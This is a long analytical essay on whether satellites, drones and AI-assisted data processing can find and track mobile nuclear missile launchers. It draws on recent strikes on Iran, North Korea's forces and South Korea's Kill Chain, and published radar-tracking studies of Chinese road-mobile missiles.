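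There is little public evidence that AI helped to find Iranian launchers. *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?*, published by This is Beirut, cites unnamed security experts who argue that "AI-assisted targeting analysis", along with better satellites and airborne sensors, has greatly shortened the time from detection to strike. This general claim is plausible, but it doesn't document any particular strike. The Financial Times and Hoffmann attribute the losses to drones, satellites, pre-war intelligence and Iran's reliance on tunnels, and their accounts don't mention AI. Software may well have sorted the drone footage, as Project Maven did in earlier wars, but the published launcher counts don't show how much difference it made.

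The failures of 1991 suggest where software could help. Analysts reported the vehicles leaving Iraqi bases as small, isolated changes, and air planners didn't recognise a general dispersal. A program that compared months of images might have detected the pattern sooner. It might also have distinguished some tanker trucks from launchers, if the sensors had recorded any difference between them.

### Why Iran's launchers were easier to find

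The coalition controlled the air over most of Iraq too, so air control alone can't explain the difference. Its crews had to reach a launch site after the missile was fired and then search for a vehicle in the dark. Drones over Iran could stay in place and watch, so an attack could follow almost as soon as a launcher appeared.

Iran's tunnels also narrowed the search. Iraq had scattered its launchers before the war, while Iran kept many in bases whose entrances its enemies knew. The attackers collapsed some entrances and apparently left others open so they could watch the few remaining exits. Hoffmann thinks that pre-war intelligence on bases and dispersal routes also helped a great deal. Iran later hid some launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges. Israel and the United States still found some of these, partly because trucks had to resupply them with missiles.

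An attacker might have none of these advantages against a nuclear-armed opponent. CSIS points out that the United States could not be sure of controlling the air in a war with China, and that drones and aircraft need such control to circle over an area until a launcher appears. Ukraine used another way to reach nuclear forces in 2025. After 18 months of preparation, its security service launched small drones from cargo trucks inside Russia and hit about 40 aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers. But bombers parked in the open are much easier to find than hidden launchers, and Russia still had its missiles and submarines.

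### Wearing a force down and disarming it

Only the first hours of these campaigns resemble a disarming strike, because a nuclear state could retaliate as soon as it understood what was happening. The attackers surprised Iran in June 2025, and JINSA notes that Iran fired no missiles for 18 hours. It then fired 150 in two waves. In 2026 it responded on the first day, firing up to 165 missiles at the Emirates alone. Either response would have been a disaster for the attacker if the missiles had been nuclear.

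The comparison is slightly unfair to the attackers, who also had other targets. CSIS's *Epic Fury* lists air defences, nuclear sites and more than 20 naval vessels among the targets American forces struck early in the 2026 war. A planned disarming strike would concentrate on nuclear weapons, and most small arsenals have far fewer launchers than Iran had. The attacker could also use nuclear warheads, which can destroy a launcher even when its position is known less exactly. The wars therefore don't set an upper limit on what a nuclear attacker could achieve.

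The forces hunting Iran's launchers relied heavily on Iran's own launches to find them. Each missile revealed its launcher's position, and the launcher then had to be reloaded before it could fire again. Iran could have protected its launchers by keeping them hidden, but it would have lost most of its influence on the war. A nuclear force can deter without firing. If it does fire, its launchers may need to do so only once, and finding them afterwards would no longer help the attacker.

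If Israel and the United States missed a launcher, they could try again the next day, and Iran might fire a few more conventional missiles in the meantime. In a nuclear war, missiles from the launchers they missed could destroy cities. Destroying two-thirds of Iran's launchers would be a major success in a conventional war, but the same rate against a force of 20 nuclear launchers would leave about seven. A slow conventional campaign against nuclear launchers would also give their owner weeks to decide whether to use the ones it had left.

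The results in Iran are more relevant to damage limitation. Fewer launchers and poorer coordination mean smaller salvos, which missile defences can handle more easily. Iran fired roughly 500 missiles at Israel in June 2025, and by Israel's count only 31 hit populated areas. But 31 nuclear explosions in populated areas would devastate a country of Israel's size.

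## North Korea's launchers and the claim that concealment is failing

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that accurate warheads have largely defeated hardening and that better sensors are now eroding concealment. They think these advances have outdated the best-known evidence that mobile missiles are safe, which is Iraq's success in hiding its launchers in 1991. They tested the claim about sensors on North Korea, a small country that relies on land-based missiles.

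Lieber and Press have a stronger case on accuracy. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their own summary of their article, puts the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and 90% in 2017. At 9%, an attacker would have needed about 25 warheads for a 90% chance of destroying one silo, even if the warheads didn't interfere with each other. In practice they would have, because a warhead that explodes wide of the silo can destroy or deflect the next one. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that Lieber and Press think this problem has gone because modern warheads don't miss. Some still break down in flight, but the attacker can compensate by sending a second warhead.

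Using two warheads per silo would raise the chance of destroying each silo from 90% to 99% if the warheads' failures were independent. An attack on 200 silos would probably still leave a survivor or two, as would an attack on 200 launchers. Adding a third warhead per silo would raise the chance of destroying all 200 to about 82%, but would require 600 warheads in total.

Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads, which can destroy a silo while exploding high enough above the ground to produce little fallout. Lieber and Press argue that a strike with few civilian deaths would be more tempting in a crisis. Limiting fallout matters in Korea, where it could drift over an American ally. But many of North Korea's launchers shelter in tunnels. To destroy a deep tunnel, an attacker would generally have to explode a warhead at or below the surface, which produces heavy fallout. Collapsing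 the entrances is easier, as Israel showed in Iran, but it may trap the missiles only temporarily.

### What the sensors could see of the roads

A heavy launcher needs a road or at least firm ground, so Lieber and Press examined how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could cover. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) summarises their main assumptions, which are that a satellite passes over the roads every 24 minutes and that drones and other aircraft watch from longer range.

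In mountainous terrain, how much ground a drone can see depends on where it flies. From outside the border, a drone at an altitude of 18 kilometres would view a road 100 kilometres away at only about 10 degrees below the horizontal. At that angle, a ridge 500 metres high could hide nearly 3 kilometres of ground behind it, compared with 500 metres for a satellite looking down at 45 degrees. Drones inside the country could see into more valleys, but they would have to survive North Korea's air defences.

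A crew could sometimes launch between satellite passes. In 2018 an American general, Paul Selva, said that North Korea could launch a ballistic missile in about 12 minutes. If a launcher came out at a random moment and was exposed for only those 12 minutes, the chance of a satellite passing over in that time would be about one in two. A longer drive would raise that chance.

But the crew can time its move to avoid the satellites. LaFoy's *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem* describes using free software and a home computer to predict what commercial camera satellites would see and when. He reasonably assumed that a government could do better. A crew that knew the schedule could come out just after one satellite had passed and fire before the next arrived. Constant drone coverage would close this gap, so the drones may matter more to the argument than the satellites do.

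MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that existing studies implicitly assume the launchers are operated poorly and so greatly underestimate how hard they are to track. Ludvik thinks readers could overestimate how exposed mobile launchers are, because Lieber and Press admit only in a footnote that the North Korean results don't carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

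Lieber and Press concede in their summary that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge", but argue that hiding them is getting harder. Good evidence supports this more modest claim. 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020) showed that commercial radar could reveal a North Korean submarine under an awning that hid it from cameras. Few people outside governments could have done this ten or twenty years earlier. However, the analysts were examining a dock where the submarine usually lay, and radar penetrates an awning much more easily than a mountain.

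### The Pentagon's secret programme

In June 2018 the Reuters reporter Phil Stewart revealed that the American military was already trying to use AI for this search. Officials described several classified programmes to anticipate the launch of a nuclear-capable missile and to track and target mobile launchers (Stewart 2018, *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program*). A pilot project focused on North Korea, and Stewart reported that the work might later extend to Iran, Russia and China.

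The Trump administration proposed tripling one programme's budget to $83 million, according to BGR's *The Pentagon Wants AI To Detect Nuclear Threats Before They Happen*. That is a large budget for developing software but a tiny one for building sensors, so the programme presumably relied on data from satellites and other systems the military already had. Stewart told the radio show Texas Standard that the work had gone from a concept to an early prototype with some successes. He expected it to need large advances before commanders trusted it enough to use it in a war room.

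Two years later, Bracken wrote in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in such searches and keeping their plans highly secret. The public record shows that the Pentagon wanted this capability and paid for a prototype, but outsiders have little basis for judging how often the software finds a real launcher. North Korea's leaders may have little more information.

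### Bracken's argument from patterns of behaviour

Paul Bracken, a professor emeritus of management and political science at Yale, thinks the gain in finding launchers will come from combining many weak signs of their presence rather than from a breakthrough in any one sensor. He calls each contact between a target and a source of information a "touchpoint". The sources include drone video, satellites, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and reports from insiders. During the Cold War, satellites passed over only occasionally and agents reported rarely. Bracken argues that contact can now be frequent and hard for the target to notice. AI would direct the sensors, extract the useful information and pass it to the weapons.

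In September, Bracken (2026) restated the argument in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* with an example from American car insurance. Drivers get a discount for installing the insurer's app, which records where they go, how hard they accelerate and even how many left turns they make. No single measurement would be enough, but the insurer combines them into a pattern for each driver. It can then tell when a teenager has taken the wheel or how someone's driving changes after an hour in a pub. Bracken considers the example highly suggestive of what the American and Chinese militaries are doing.

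The same method could work against a missile unit because a launcher depends on people and vehicles that are easier to observe than the launcher. Guards, repair crews and supply trucks may change their routine before the launcher leaves its tunnel. If three kinds of source each had a 40% chance of noticing a departure, and their failures were independent, at least one would notice it 78% of the time. But the real chance would be lower if an order to keep phones off and stop supply runs could make several sources fail at once.

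The insurer also has advantages that an intelligence agency lacks. Its customers install the app willingly and drive most days, and it can check its predictions against accident claims. A launcher crew has good reason to avoid leaving a record, and its vehicle may rarely leave hiding. The agency can learn how the crew behaves on exercises, but it has no examples of the crew preparing for nuclear war. Bracken's method therefore seems best suited to finding bases and learning peacetime routines. It may be least reliable in a crisis, when a state has most reason to change those routines.

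Bracken reports that American and British nuclear planners were very worried about their own exposure to tracking and cyber attack. This is good evidence that professionals take the danger seriously, though it doesn't show that anyone can track a whole missile force. He also thinks North Korea and Pakistan have been slow to recognise the danger. In a crisis, either might send all its launchers out of their bases, partly for safety and partly to show resolve. He writes that no country has ever done this. If the opponent could follow the launchers, dispersal would make them easier to destroy and give the opponent a reason to attack.

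### From a visible road to a launcher under fire

Horowitz and his colleagues accept that AI could speed up the processing of surveillance data but doubt that it would change a government's decision about nuclear war. Despite decoys and other deception, the attacker would have to find and track all the mobile weapons at the same time, and quickly enough to strike them. They also point out that Lieber and Press assume working sensors and data links. That assumption fits a surprise attack in peacetime better than one that grows out of a conventional war, in which the defender would already be trying to jam or destroy the sensors and links.

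The second case may be more likely in Korea. The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence is crumbling in Korea* (2024) predicts that any failure of deterrence will begin with limited North Korean coercion that escalates. North Korea would then have time to move its launchers before anyone decided to attack them.

Combining the data is a separate problem. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on East Asian nuclear weapons, asked in Inside Science whether anyone could bring together so much satellite information "with very high reliability" and deliver it in time to act.

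Analysts can study a building for years and still disagree about its purpose. Radio Free Asia's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026) describes 21 drive-through shelters, each about 52 metres long, that appeared in satellite images between 2023 and early 2025. Experts thought the shelters could hold either missile launchers or rocket artillery. Joseph Bermudez, an imagery analyst at CSIS, told Radio Free Asia that rocket artillery was more likely, but neither weapon had appeared in the images. Software has to classify similarly ambiguous images in less time, and across a whole country even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than there are real launchers.

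Tunnels further reduce the time available. According to CSIS, North Korea almost always keeps the launchers, missiles and warheads at its missile bases in underground facilities, and the bases are not launch sites. In war, crews would probably fuel and arm the missiles underground, then drive to one of several sites chosen in advance. Bermudez says in WJCT's *Commercial Satellites Reveal North Korean Missile Base* that a launch site only needs to be flat and level, and that a highway would work very well. An attacker that knows where the base is still doesn't know which site the launcher will use.

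Tunnels have weaknesses too. The National Interest's *North Korea's Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)* points out that satellites can detect digging, debris piles, power lines and roads strong enough for launchers. An attacker could then watch the entrances, as Israel and the United States did in Iran. But to disarm North Korea, it would have to deal with every entrance almost at once, including those it hadn't discovered.

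### South Korea's plan to strike first

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it has built much of its defence around destroying North Korea's before they can be fired. Bowers and Hiim (2021) describe the plan in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas*. The "Kill Chain" would detect preparations for an imminent attack and strike the launchers with conventional missiles and aircraft. Missile defences would try to intercept any missiles the North still managed to fire. South Korea would also retaliate against the North's leaders and military headquarters. It announced the strike and defence plans in 2012 and the retaliation plan after North Korea's fifth nuclear test in 2016.

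Bowers and Hiim see the strategy as a hedge against abandonment by the United States. South Korea planned to spend about $28 billion on these capabilities from 2020 to 2024, nearly four times the figure in its plan for 2016 to 2020. But it relied heavily on American surveillance, which gave Washington a way to restrain it. Yang reports in *A Quick Look at North Korea* that about 40 very small satellites are planned by 2030, with a revisit time of no more than 30 minutes. If they passed over every 30 minutes, those satellites alone would miss a launcher exposed for 12 minutes about 60% of the time.

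The original Kill Chain plan allowed 30 minutes from detecting a coming launch to destroying the launcher. If North Korea can fire within 12 minutes, the South has to attack on earlier and weaker signs of a launch. The number of targets is another problem. South Korean lawmakers have suggested that the North has as many as 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles. Bowers and Hiim estimate that the South's F-15K aircraft could deliver 86 long-range cruise missiles in a first strike. The South also has many missiles on the ground and at sea, but it would need some of them to attack the North Korean artillery within range of Seoul.

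According to a press report, South Korea aimed to destroy 70% of North Korea's long-range artillery and missiles within 24 hours. If it achieved that rate against 200 launchers, 60 would remain, and they would have had a day to fire.

North Korea's large conventional missile force also protects its small nuclear arsenal, because an attacker may not know which launchers carry nuclear warheads. Suppose 30 of the 200 do. An attacker that destroyed 90% of all the launchers would have only about a 4% chance of destroying all 30, and three nuclear launchers would survive on average. Surveillance that could pick out the nuclear units would therefore help an attacker much more than surveillance that only found more launchers. North Korea used to depend on a small number of converted Chinese logging vehicles to launch its longest-range missiles, but the Heritage Foundation's *North Korea* reports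 that the country can now build large launchers itself, which makes it easier to add more.

Bowers and Hiim argue that South Korea's strategy may still deter, because the North's leaders can't be certain that a strike by the South would fail. The same uncertainty can be dangerous in a crisis, because it gives the North a reason to fire early or to let commanders fire without further orders. The threat to kill the North's leaders also gives them less reason to hold back.

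### North Korea's conditions for nuclear use

North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces closely fits this concern. It permits nuclear use in response to an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, any kind of attack on the leadership or the nuclear command, or a devastating attack on important strategic targets. North Korea may also fire first if it judges any of these attacks to be imminent. The law further allows nuclear use to stop a war from spreading or dragging on, or in another crisis that threatens the state's existence.

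The Kill Chain and this law create the reciprocal danger that Schelling described. South Korea plans to strike if it thinks the North is about to fire, and the law permits the North to fire if it thinks such a strike is coming. Better surveillance could show the South that a launcher movement was only an exercise, but it could also detect more movements that look threatening.

The law also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the nuclear command and control system. This needn't mean that a machine would fire the missiles. Kim Jong Un, who has sole authority over nuclear weapons under the law, could have left standing orders for commanders to carry out if they lost contact with him. The law doesn't specify the arrangement, perhaps deliberately, so that an enemy can't count on preventing retaliation by killing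 Kim.

The arrangement depends on crews receiving the order or knowing when to act without one. An attacker might try to disrupt their communications by cyber attack as well as bombing. Cutting those links could prevent a launch, or it could convince a commander that the conditions for automatic retaliation had been met. An ordinary communications failure during a conventional war could have the same effect.

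## China's road-mobile missiles and radar satellites

China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, and its missile crews can drive on ordinary roads far inland. The drones and aircraft that did much of the hunting over Iran couldn't watch those roads in peacetime, and probably couldn't in a war either. Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon of the US Space Force said at a panel held by an American air and space forces association that radar aircraft would not survive off China's coast at the start of a war (AFA, *Moving Target Indications from Space*, 2026). Satellites would therefore have to do most of the searching.

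Continuous tracking of a moving launcher requires radar, because satellites with cameras would lose it very quickly. Fetter and Sankaran found that a satellite could have photographed four fixed American bases at once in only 0.7% of the hours in 2021. Even three of the four were visible together less than 10% of the time. A launcher could reach a new hiding place in one night or during a spell of cloud. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could drive 400 kilometres in a ten-hour night.

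### Picking out a truck from orbit

The Doppler frequency shift that GMTI relies on reveals only a vehicle's radial speed, the part of its motion directly towards or away from the radar. This is hard to measure from orbit. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007), the ground moves at about 15,000 miles an hour (6.7 kilometres a second) relative to a low satellite. A launcher driving at 20 kilometres an hour changes that by at most 5.6 metres a second, less than a thousandth.

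If the radar beam were infinitely narrow, software could simply subtract the satellite's own motion. But a real beam covers a patch of ground. The front of the patch is approaching the satellite while the back is receding, so even motionless ground returns echoes with a spread of apparent speeds. For a radar looking out to the side, the spread is roughly

V × λ / L

where V is the satellite's speed over the ground, λ is the radar's wavelength and L is the length of its antenna. The study's standard antenna was 16 metres long and used a wavelength of 3 centimetres. That gives a spread of about 13 metres a second, or a little over 6 on either side of the middle. A launcher moving at 5.6 metres a second is lost among the echoes from fields and buildings. The study's larger antenna, 25 metres long, narrows the spread to about 4 metres a second on either side, so a launcher heading straight for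 the satellite would just stand out.

Engineers can recover some of the lost vehicles with software that estimates the signal the ground alone would return and subtracts it. With the smaller antenna, the software would have to perform close to its theoretical limit to detect anything slower than about 32 kilometres an hour. Under a more cautious assumption about the software, constellations of five to 21 such satellites could detect a vehicle moving at 18 kilometres an hour only 1% to 7% of the time. With ideal software, the figures for all the designs ranged from 17% to 64%. Canada's RADARSAT-2 has shown that a radar satellite can detect slow vehicles, but detecting one occasionally is much easier than tracking it continuously.

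Hills, buildings and trees block the radar's view, most of all when the satellite is low in the sky. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, worked out the angles for a launcher about 3 metres high. He found that a three-storey building 3 metres from the launcher would hide it from any satellite on that side less than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also can't pick out a launcher when it looks almost straight down, above 70 degrees in Li's model, because the ground's echo swamps everything else. That leaves only the angles between 51 and 70 degrees, and Li put the chance of detection at less than one in four. The radar's chances were slightly better when the obstacle was a hillside sloping at 45 degrees, and close to zero on a road lined with spreading trees.

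When a launcher parks and GMTI loses it, the satellite can switch to SAR and image it, but only once its operators realise it has parked. GMTI also loses a launcher driving across the radar's line of sight, because its speed towards or away from the radar is close to zero. By Li's figures, a launcher travelling in a straight line at 20 kilometres an hour could disappear this way for 36 to 100 seconds and cover 200 to 560 metres. When the radar detects a moving vehicle again, it may be a different one.

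### Keeping hold of one launcher

If a launcher can drive in any direction at speed v, the search area after a gap of t between looks is π(vt)², so it grows with the square of the gap. The table uses a speed of 20 kilometres an hour and, for illustration, an assumed density of one similar-looking truck per 10 square kilometres.

| Gap between looks | Farthest the launcher can go | Area to search | Similar trucks in that area |
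|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.3 km | 0.35 sq km | Almost none |
| 5 minutes | 1.7 km | 9 sq km | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 sq km | 3 or 4 |
| 30 minutes | 10 km | 314 sq km | 31 |
| 60 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 sq km | 126 |

Real road networks would limit the search somewhat. The last column matters most for tracking. With a one-minute gap, the next truck the satellite detects is almost certainly the same one. After half an hour, the system has to choose among dozens, and a wrong choice may leave it tracking a civilian truck.

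The Congressional Budget Office simulated this problem with a vehicle that moved at random among others that looked like it. Even with ideal software, satellites with the smaller antenna tracked the right vehicle for less than four minutes on average. The larger antenna extended this to five or six minutes. Tracking individual vehicles also limits how much ground a satellite can watch, because the radar may have to return to each spot every ten seconds. At that rate, and under the cautious assumption about software, the radar with the smaller antenna could cover about 8,000 square kilometres, less than a thousandth of China.

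Satellites also have to hand over the tracking of each launcher from one to the next. In Li's model, each satellite keeps a given place in view for about 13 minutes, so tracking one launcher through a two-hour drive takes about nine handovers, and tracking 20 takes about 180. If each handover independently had a 99% chance of success, the chance of losing none of the launchers would be about 16%. The searchers might find a lost launcher again when it returned to a known base, but by then they might have lost another.

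### Three calculations

Li wanted to know whether mobility would protect China's DF-31, a long-range missile carried on a road vehicle. He assumed that China had a force of about 20 and no effective system to warn of an attack. From published photographs and Chinese road regulations, he estimated that the launcher was 18 metres long and weighed about 56 tonnes, close to the limits for ordinary roads. He thought China might have accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to keep the launcher that size.

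Li first assumed that the United States knew where every launcher was when it began its attack. Missiles from submarines would arrive about 14 minutes later, and the launchers would be driving all that time. At 20 kilometres an hour, two to four warheads could cover everywhere one launcher could have gone. At 40 kilometres an hour it would take eight to 16, and at 90, which would be technically challenging for such a vehicle, 40 to 80. The number rises so quickly because the area a launcher could reach grows with the square of its speed. Li concluded that the United States had enough warheads to destroy all 20 launchers, even if they kept moving after being found.

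That result depends on the size of the force. At 16 warheads per launcher, destroying 20 launchers would take 320 warheads, but destroying 100 would take 1,600, nearly all of the 1,770 that the United States now deploys. China has enlarged its force since Li wrote, so destroying the launchers, even once they are found, would take more warheads than in his example.

Li then asked whether 21 radar satellites could follow a launcher from one hiding place to another in peacetime. He generously assumed that the radar could detect a vehicle with a radial speed of only 2.4 kilometres an hour, a design goal of Discoverer II, an American programme that Congress had ended in 2000. He still concluded that the satellites would lose the launchers if China used simple countermeasures.

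The Congressional Budget Office reached a similar result with almost the opposite assumptions. It assumed radars that were much worse at detecting slow vehicles, but a driver who wasn't trying to escape. It modelled North Korea, so its results apply only roughly to China. The office also considered a launcher that had just fired and whose position infrared satellites had reported, although a disarming strike has to find launchers that haven't fired. The United States would need 35 to 45 radar satellites to have a 95% chance of finding that launcher in the three or four minutes before it drove away.

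The most complete of the three calculations is in *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He simulated satellite constellations, modelled how uncertain the searcher would be about each launcher's position, and planned attacks on model forces belonging to a major power and a weaker one. He estimated that an attacker would need 50 or more satellites for its warheads to be effective, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. This is more useful than an estimate of how often a launcher is in view. He also found that such systems were vulnerable to several countermeasures that were cheap or that states already had, and concluded that the satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles.

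| | Li | Congressional Budget Office | MacDonald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | About 20 Chinese launchers | One vehicle in North Korea | Launcher forces of a major and a weaker power |
| Satellites | 21 | 5, 9 or 21 | As many as tracking requires |
| Evasion by the crew | Shadow, changes of direction, radar stealth, decoys | Random movement among similar vehicles | Several cheap countermeasures |
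| Result | Continuous tracking fails | Tracks last about 6 minutes at most | Tracking takes 50 or more satellites and is easy to counter |
| Cost | No estimate of his own | $66 billion to $94 billion for 21 satellites over 20 years | A few hundred billion dollars |

It is reassuring for China that the three calculations find the search would fail for different reasons. A radar much better than the Congressional Budget Office expected would still face Li's countermeasures, and the radar's limits would still help protect a careless missile crew. But all three calculations date from a time when radar satellites were rare and very expensive, so the judgement that tracking would cost too much is the part most likely to be out of date.

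### Cheaper satellites, weaker radars

Cost estimates for these systems have often been wrong, both too high and too low. Discoverer II's planners expected to pay about $100 million per satellite and less than $10 billion to run a large constellation for 20 years. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for 21 satellites was at least six times as high, at $3 billion to $4.5 billion per satellite over the system's life, of which a little over $1 billion was for building and launching the first set. If MacDonald's 50 satellites cost $200 billion, each would cost $4 billion, which is within the Budget Office's range.

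ICEYE's small SAR satellites cost $5 million to $10 million each, at most one-hundredth as much as each satellite in the first set in the 2007 study, but their radars are also about 100 times weaker. Fetter and Sankaran compare radars by multiplying transmitting power by antenna area, which determines how fast a radar can search. ICEYE's radar scores 4.1, and the Congressional Budget Office's design scores 400. Matching the combined search power of 21 large satellites would take about 2,050 small ones and cost $10 billion to $20 billion before launch. The 2007 study estimated that the 21 would cost $22 billion to $27 billion, including launch, in the dollars of the time. Small satellites are therefore cheaper for the same search power, but by far less than a factor of 100.

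A larger constellation can partly make up for weaker radars because it has satellites closer to the target, and the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance. Li's range equation implies that a radar 100 times weaker than the one he assumed could detect an ordinary launcher at about 1,200 kilometres instead of 2,800. About 340 such satellites would give the same coverage as his 21. At ICEYE's prices, they would cost $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion, which several governments could afford.

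But that calculation covers only the strength of the echo. Small satellites usually have short antennas, which make the Doppler problem worse. With a 3-metre antenna, the formula given earlier gives a spread of apparent speeds from motionless ground of about 67 metres a second, five times as wide as with the 16-metre antenna. A launcher driving at 20 kilometres an hour would be very hard to pick out. Adding satellites doesn't narrow the spread for any of them.

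Small radars are much better suited to SAR imaging of parked vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could cover the Earth's surface persistently. Coverage depends heavily on how much detail the searcher needs. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that about 150 of the satellites it considered could image a typical place 90% of the time at a resolution of one metre, but less than half the time at 10 centimetres. An 18-metre launcher would show up in the coarser image as a long vehicle, but the searcher would still have to distinguish it from other long vehicles.

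A military satellite needn't be as small as ICEYE's or as expensive as the ones in the 2007 study. Launch prices have fallen from about $65,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, which makes a long antenna cheaper to launch. If a satellite with a full-sized antenna cost $100 million, 50 of them would cost $5 billion to build. MacDonald may well be right that tracking takes at least 50 satellites, but his cost estimate is probably too high.

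Sending the data to the ground has also become easier. In its most detailed wide-area mode, a GMTI radar in the 2007 study produced about 18 gigabits a second. Sending this through the relay satellites of the time would have delayed the results by 40 minutes to three hours, making them useless for following a truck. Each Starlink communications satellite can carry 20 gigabits a second, and SpaceX had more than 5,800 working in April 2024.

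### What the United States is building

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, already has hundreds of satellites in low orbit. After a launch in May, Machi (2026) reported in *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* that the agency says this constellation now supports ground tracking. This is significant because a constellation of 21 satellites seemed ambitious in 2007. But a satellite can support the mission without being able to follow a truck on its own.

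In August 2025, a Space Force general said that the first satellites built for ground moving target indication (GMTI) would launch within a year. The service corrected her the next day. Breaking Defense's *Space Force launching sats to ‘enable’ GMTI ahead of mission-dedicated birds* (2025) reports that the Space Force doesn't expect to launch dedicated satellites before 2028, and that the earlier ones "were built primarily for other missions". The general described the equipment already in orbit as cameras and "a low-end radar capability". That fits a system that photographs vehicles often and collects some data on their movement, but doesn't yet have the specialised radars.

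Dan Stewart, speaking for the NRO on the AFA panel in February 2026, said that the agency would launch a GMTI demonstration later that year and was practising with movement data from satellites already in orbit. He called the work hard and expected the volume of data to be overwhelming without machine learning and automatic target recognition. AI probably matters most to the project in processing this data, since no team of analysts could match thousands of moving dots from one satellite to the next.

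Gagnon said on the same panel that the United States used to do this work with 16 JSTARS radar aircraft, which watched two areas, each about the size of West Virginia, for eight to ten hours at a time. He said the Space Force hopes the finished satellite system will work everywhere, day and night. The targets include tanks, trucks and ships, and SpaceNews' *Pentagon budget affirms Space Force role tracking moving targets from orbit* also lists mobile missile launchers.

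The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026), part of the American budget request for fiscal year 2027, lists $1,016.6 million to buy GMTI satellites, after deducting $35 million already provided for advance purchases. The year before, Congress had approved $154.5 million plus that $35 million. The document doesn't list the number of GMTI satellites, although it lists quantities for some other programmes, such as two GPS satellites for $681 million. The GMTI money would buy 100 to 200 satellites at ICEYE's prices, but might not buy one at the prices in the 2007 study.

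Research money is harder to divide between ground and air targets. Breaking Defense's *Space Force programs supporting Golden Dome see big FY27 budget boost* (2026) reports a request of $1.06 billion for tracking moving targets from space, with $253 million in the regular budget and $803 million that depends on a separate spending bill. An analysis by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, published in Hindusthan Samachar's *US Space Force Seeks $1.06Bln for Space-Based Target Tracking in FY2027*, assigns only the $253 million to targets on land and at sea and the rest to aircraft. If that is right, the request for ground tracking totals about $1.27 billion in all.

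The programme for tracking aircraft is separate and much larger. The budget request includes $7.056 billion to buy satellites for it, but this money also depends on the separate bill. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* announces a $4.16 billion agreement with SpaceX, which is meant to put satellites in orbit by 2028. These satellites track objects in the air, which move much faster than trucks. Adding their cost to that of the ground programme would greatly overstate US spending on the search for launchers.

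SpaceNews reports planned GMTI spending of $5.7 billion over five years, with $2.6 billion for procurement and $3.1 billion for research. This is far below the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $33 billion to $46 billion for developing and buying 21 satellites. The new satellites may be much cheaper, there may be few of them, or the NRO may be paying for much of the program. Breaking Defense reports that any NRO contribution and the technical details are classified, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

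The United States also hasn't disclosed the figures that would settle the technical argument: how slowly a vehicle can move before the satellites lose it, how many satellites carry suitable radars, how often they return to the same place, and how long they can follow one truck in traffic. No published trial has tested the system against a crew trying to evade it. The budget shows that the United States expects the system to be useful, but a system that is very useful against a column of tanks can still lose a single launcher on a wooded road.

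### Hiding from hundreds of satellites

A larger constellation most weakens countermeasures that depend on the satellites' positions. Li advised China to move its launchers when the weather was cloudy and the satellites were badly placed. A crew that could predict the orbits of 21 satellites might find such a moment, but with several hundred in orbit it might wait a very long time. Driving across a radar's line of sight also stops working when a second satellite observes from another direction, because a launcher crossing one satellite's line of sight may be driving straight toward the other.

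Radar shadow also becomes less useful when several satellites watch the same place, because a building or hill on one side of the road hides a launcher only from satellites on that side. Li recognised that the United States could respond this way. Roads between steep slopes or under trees would still give good cover, and a tunnel would hide a launcher completely from any number of radars. But the crew would have fewer roads to choose from, and a searcher could concentrate on the gaps between the covered stretches.

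Radar stealth is a more effective defense against cheap satellites. Li proposed enclosing the launcher in a box with flat, slightly tilted sides, which would reflect most of the radar's energy away from the satellite. A truck does not have to fly, so its shape is less constrained than an aircraft's. He calculated how many satellites would be needed to maintain the same coverage at smaller values of the launcher's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar.

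| Radar cross-section | Satellites needed |
|---|---|
| 10 square metres (ordinary launcher) | 21 |
| 2 square metres | 50 |
| 0.2 square metres | 200 |
| 0.01 square metres (theoretical limit) | 2,139 |

The last row is too favourable to the searcher, because at that cross-section each satellite could detect the launcher only when almost overhead, where Li's radar has a blind spot. The calculation also assumes full-strength radars. If they were 100 times weaker, a launcher with a cross-section of 0.2 square metres would already be undetectable from an orbit 1,000 kilometres up. A lower orbit would help, but each satellite would then cover less of the Earth.

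A real launcher with wheels, mud and badly fitting panels would not reach the theoretical limit, and Li admits that the front is hard to disguise because the driver has to see out. A second satellite might also pick up some of the energy that the panels reflect away from the first. But the cover costs very little compared with a satellite, and reducing the echo to a fifth would be enough to raise the number of full-strength satellites needed from 21 to 50.

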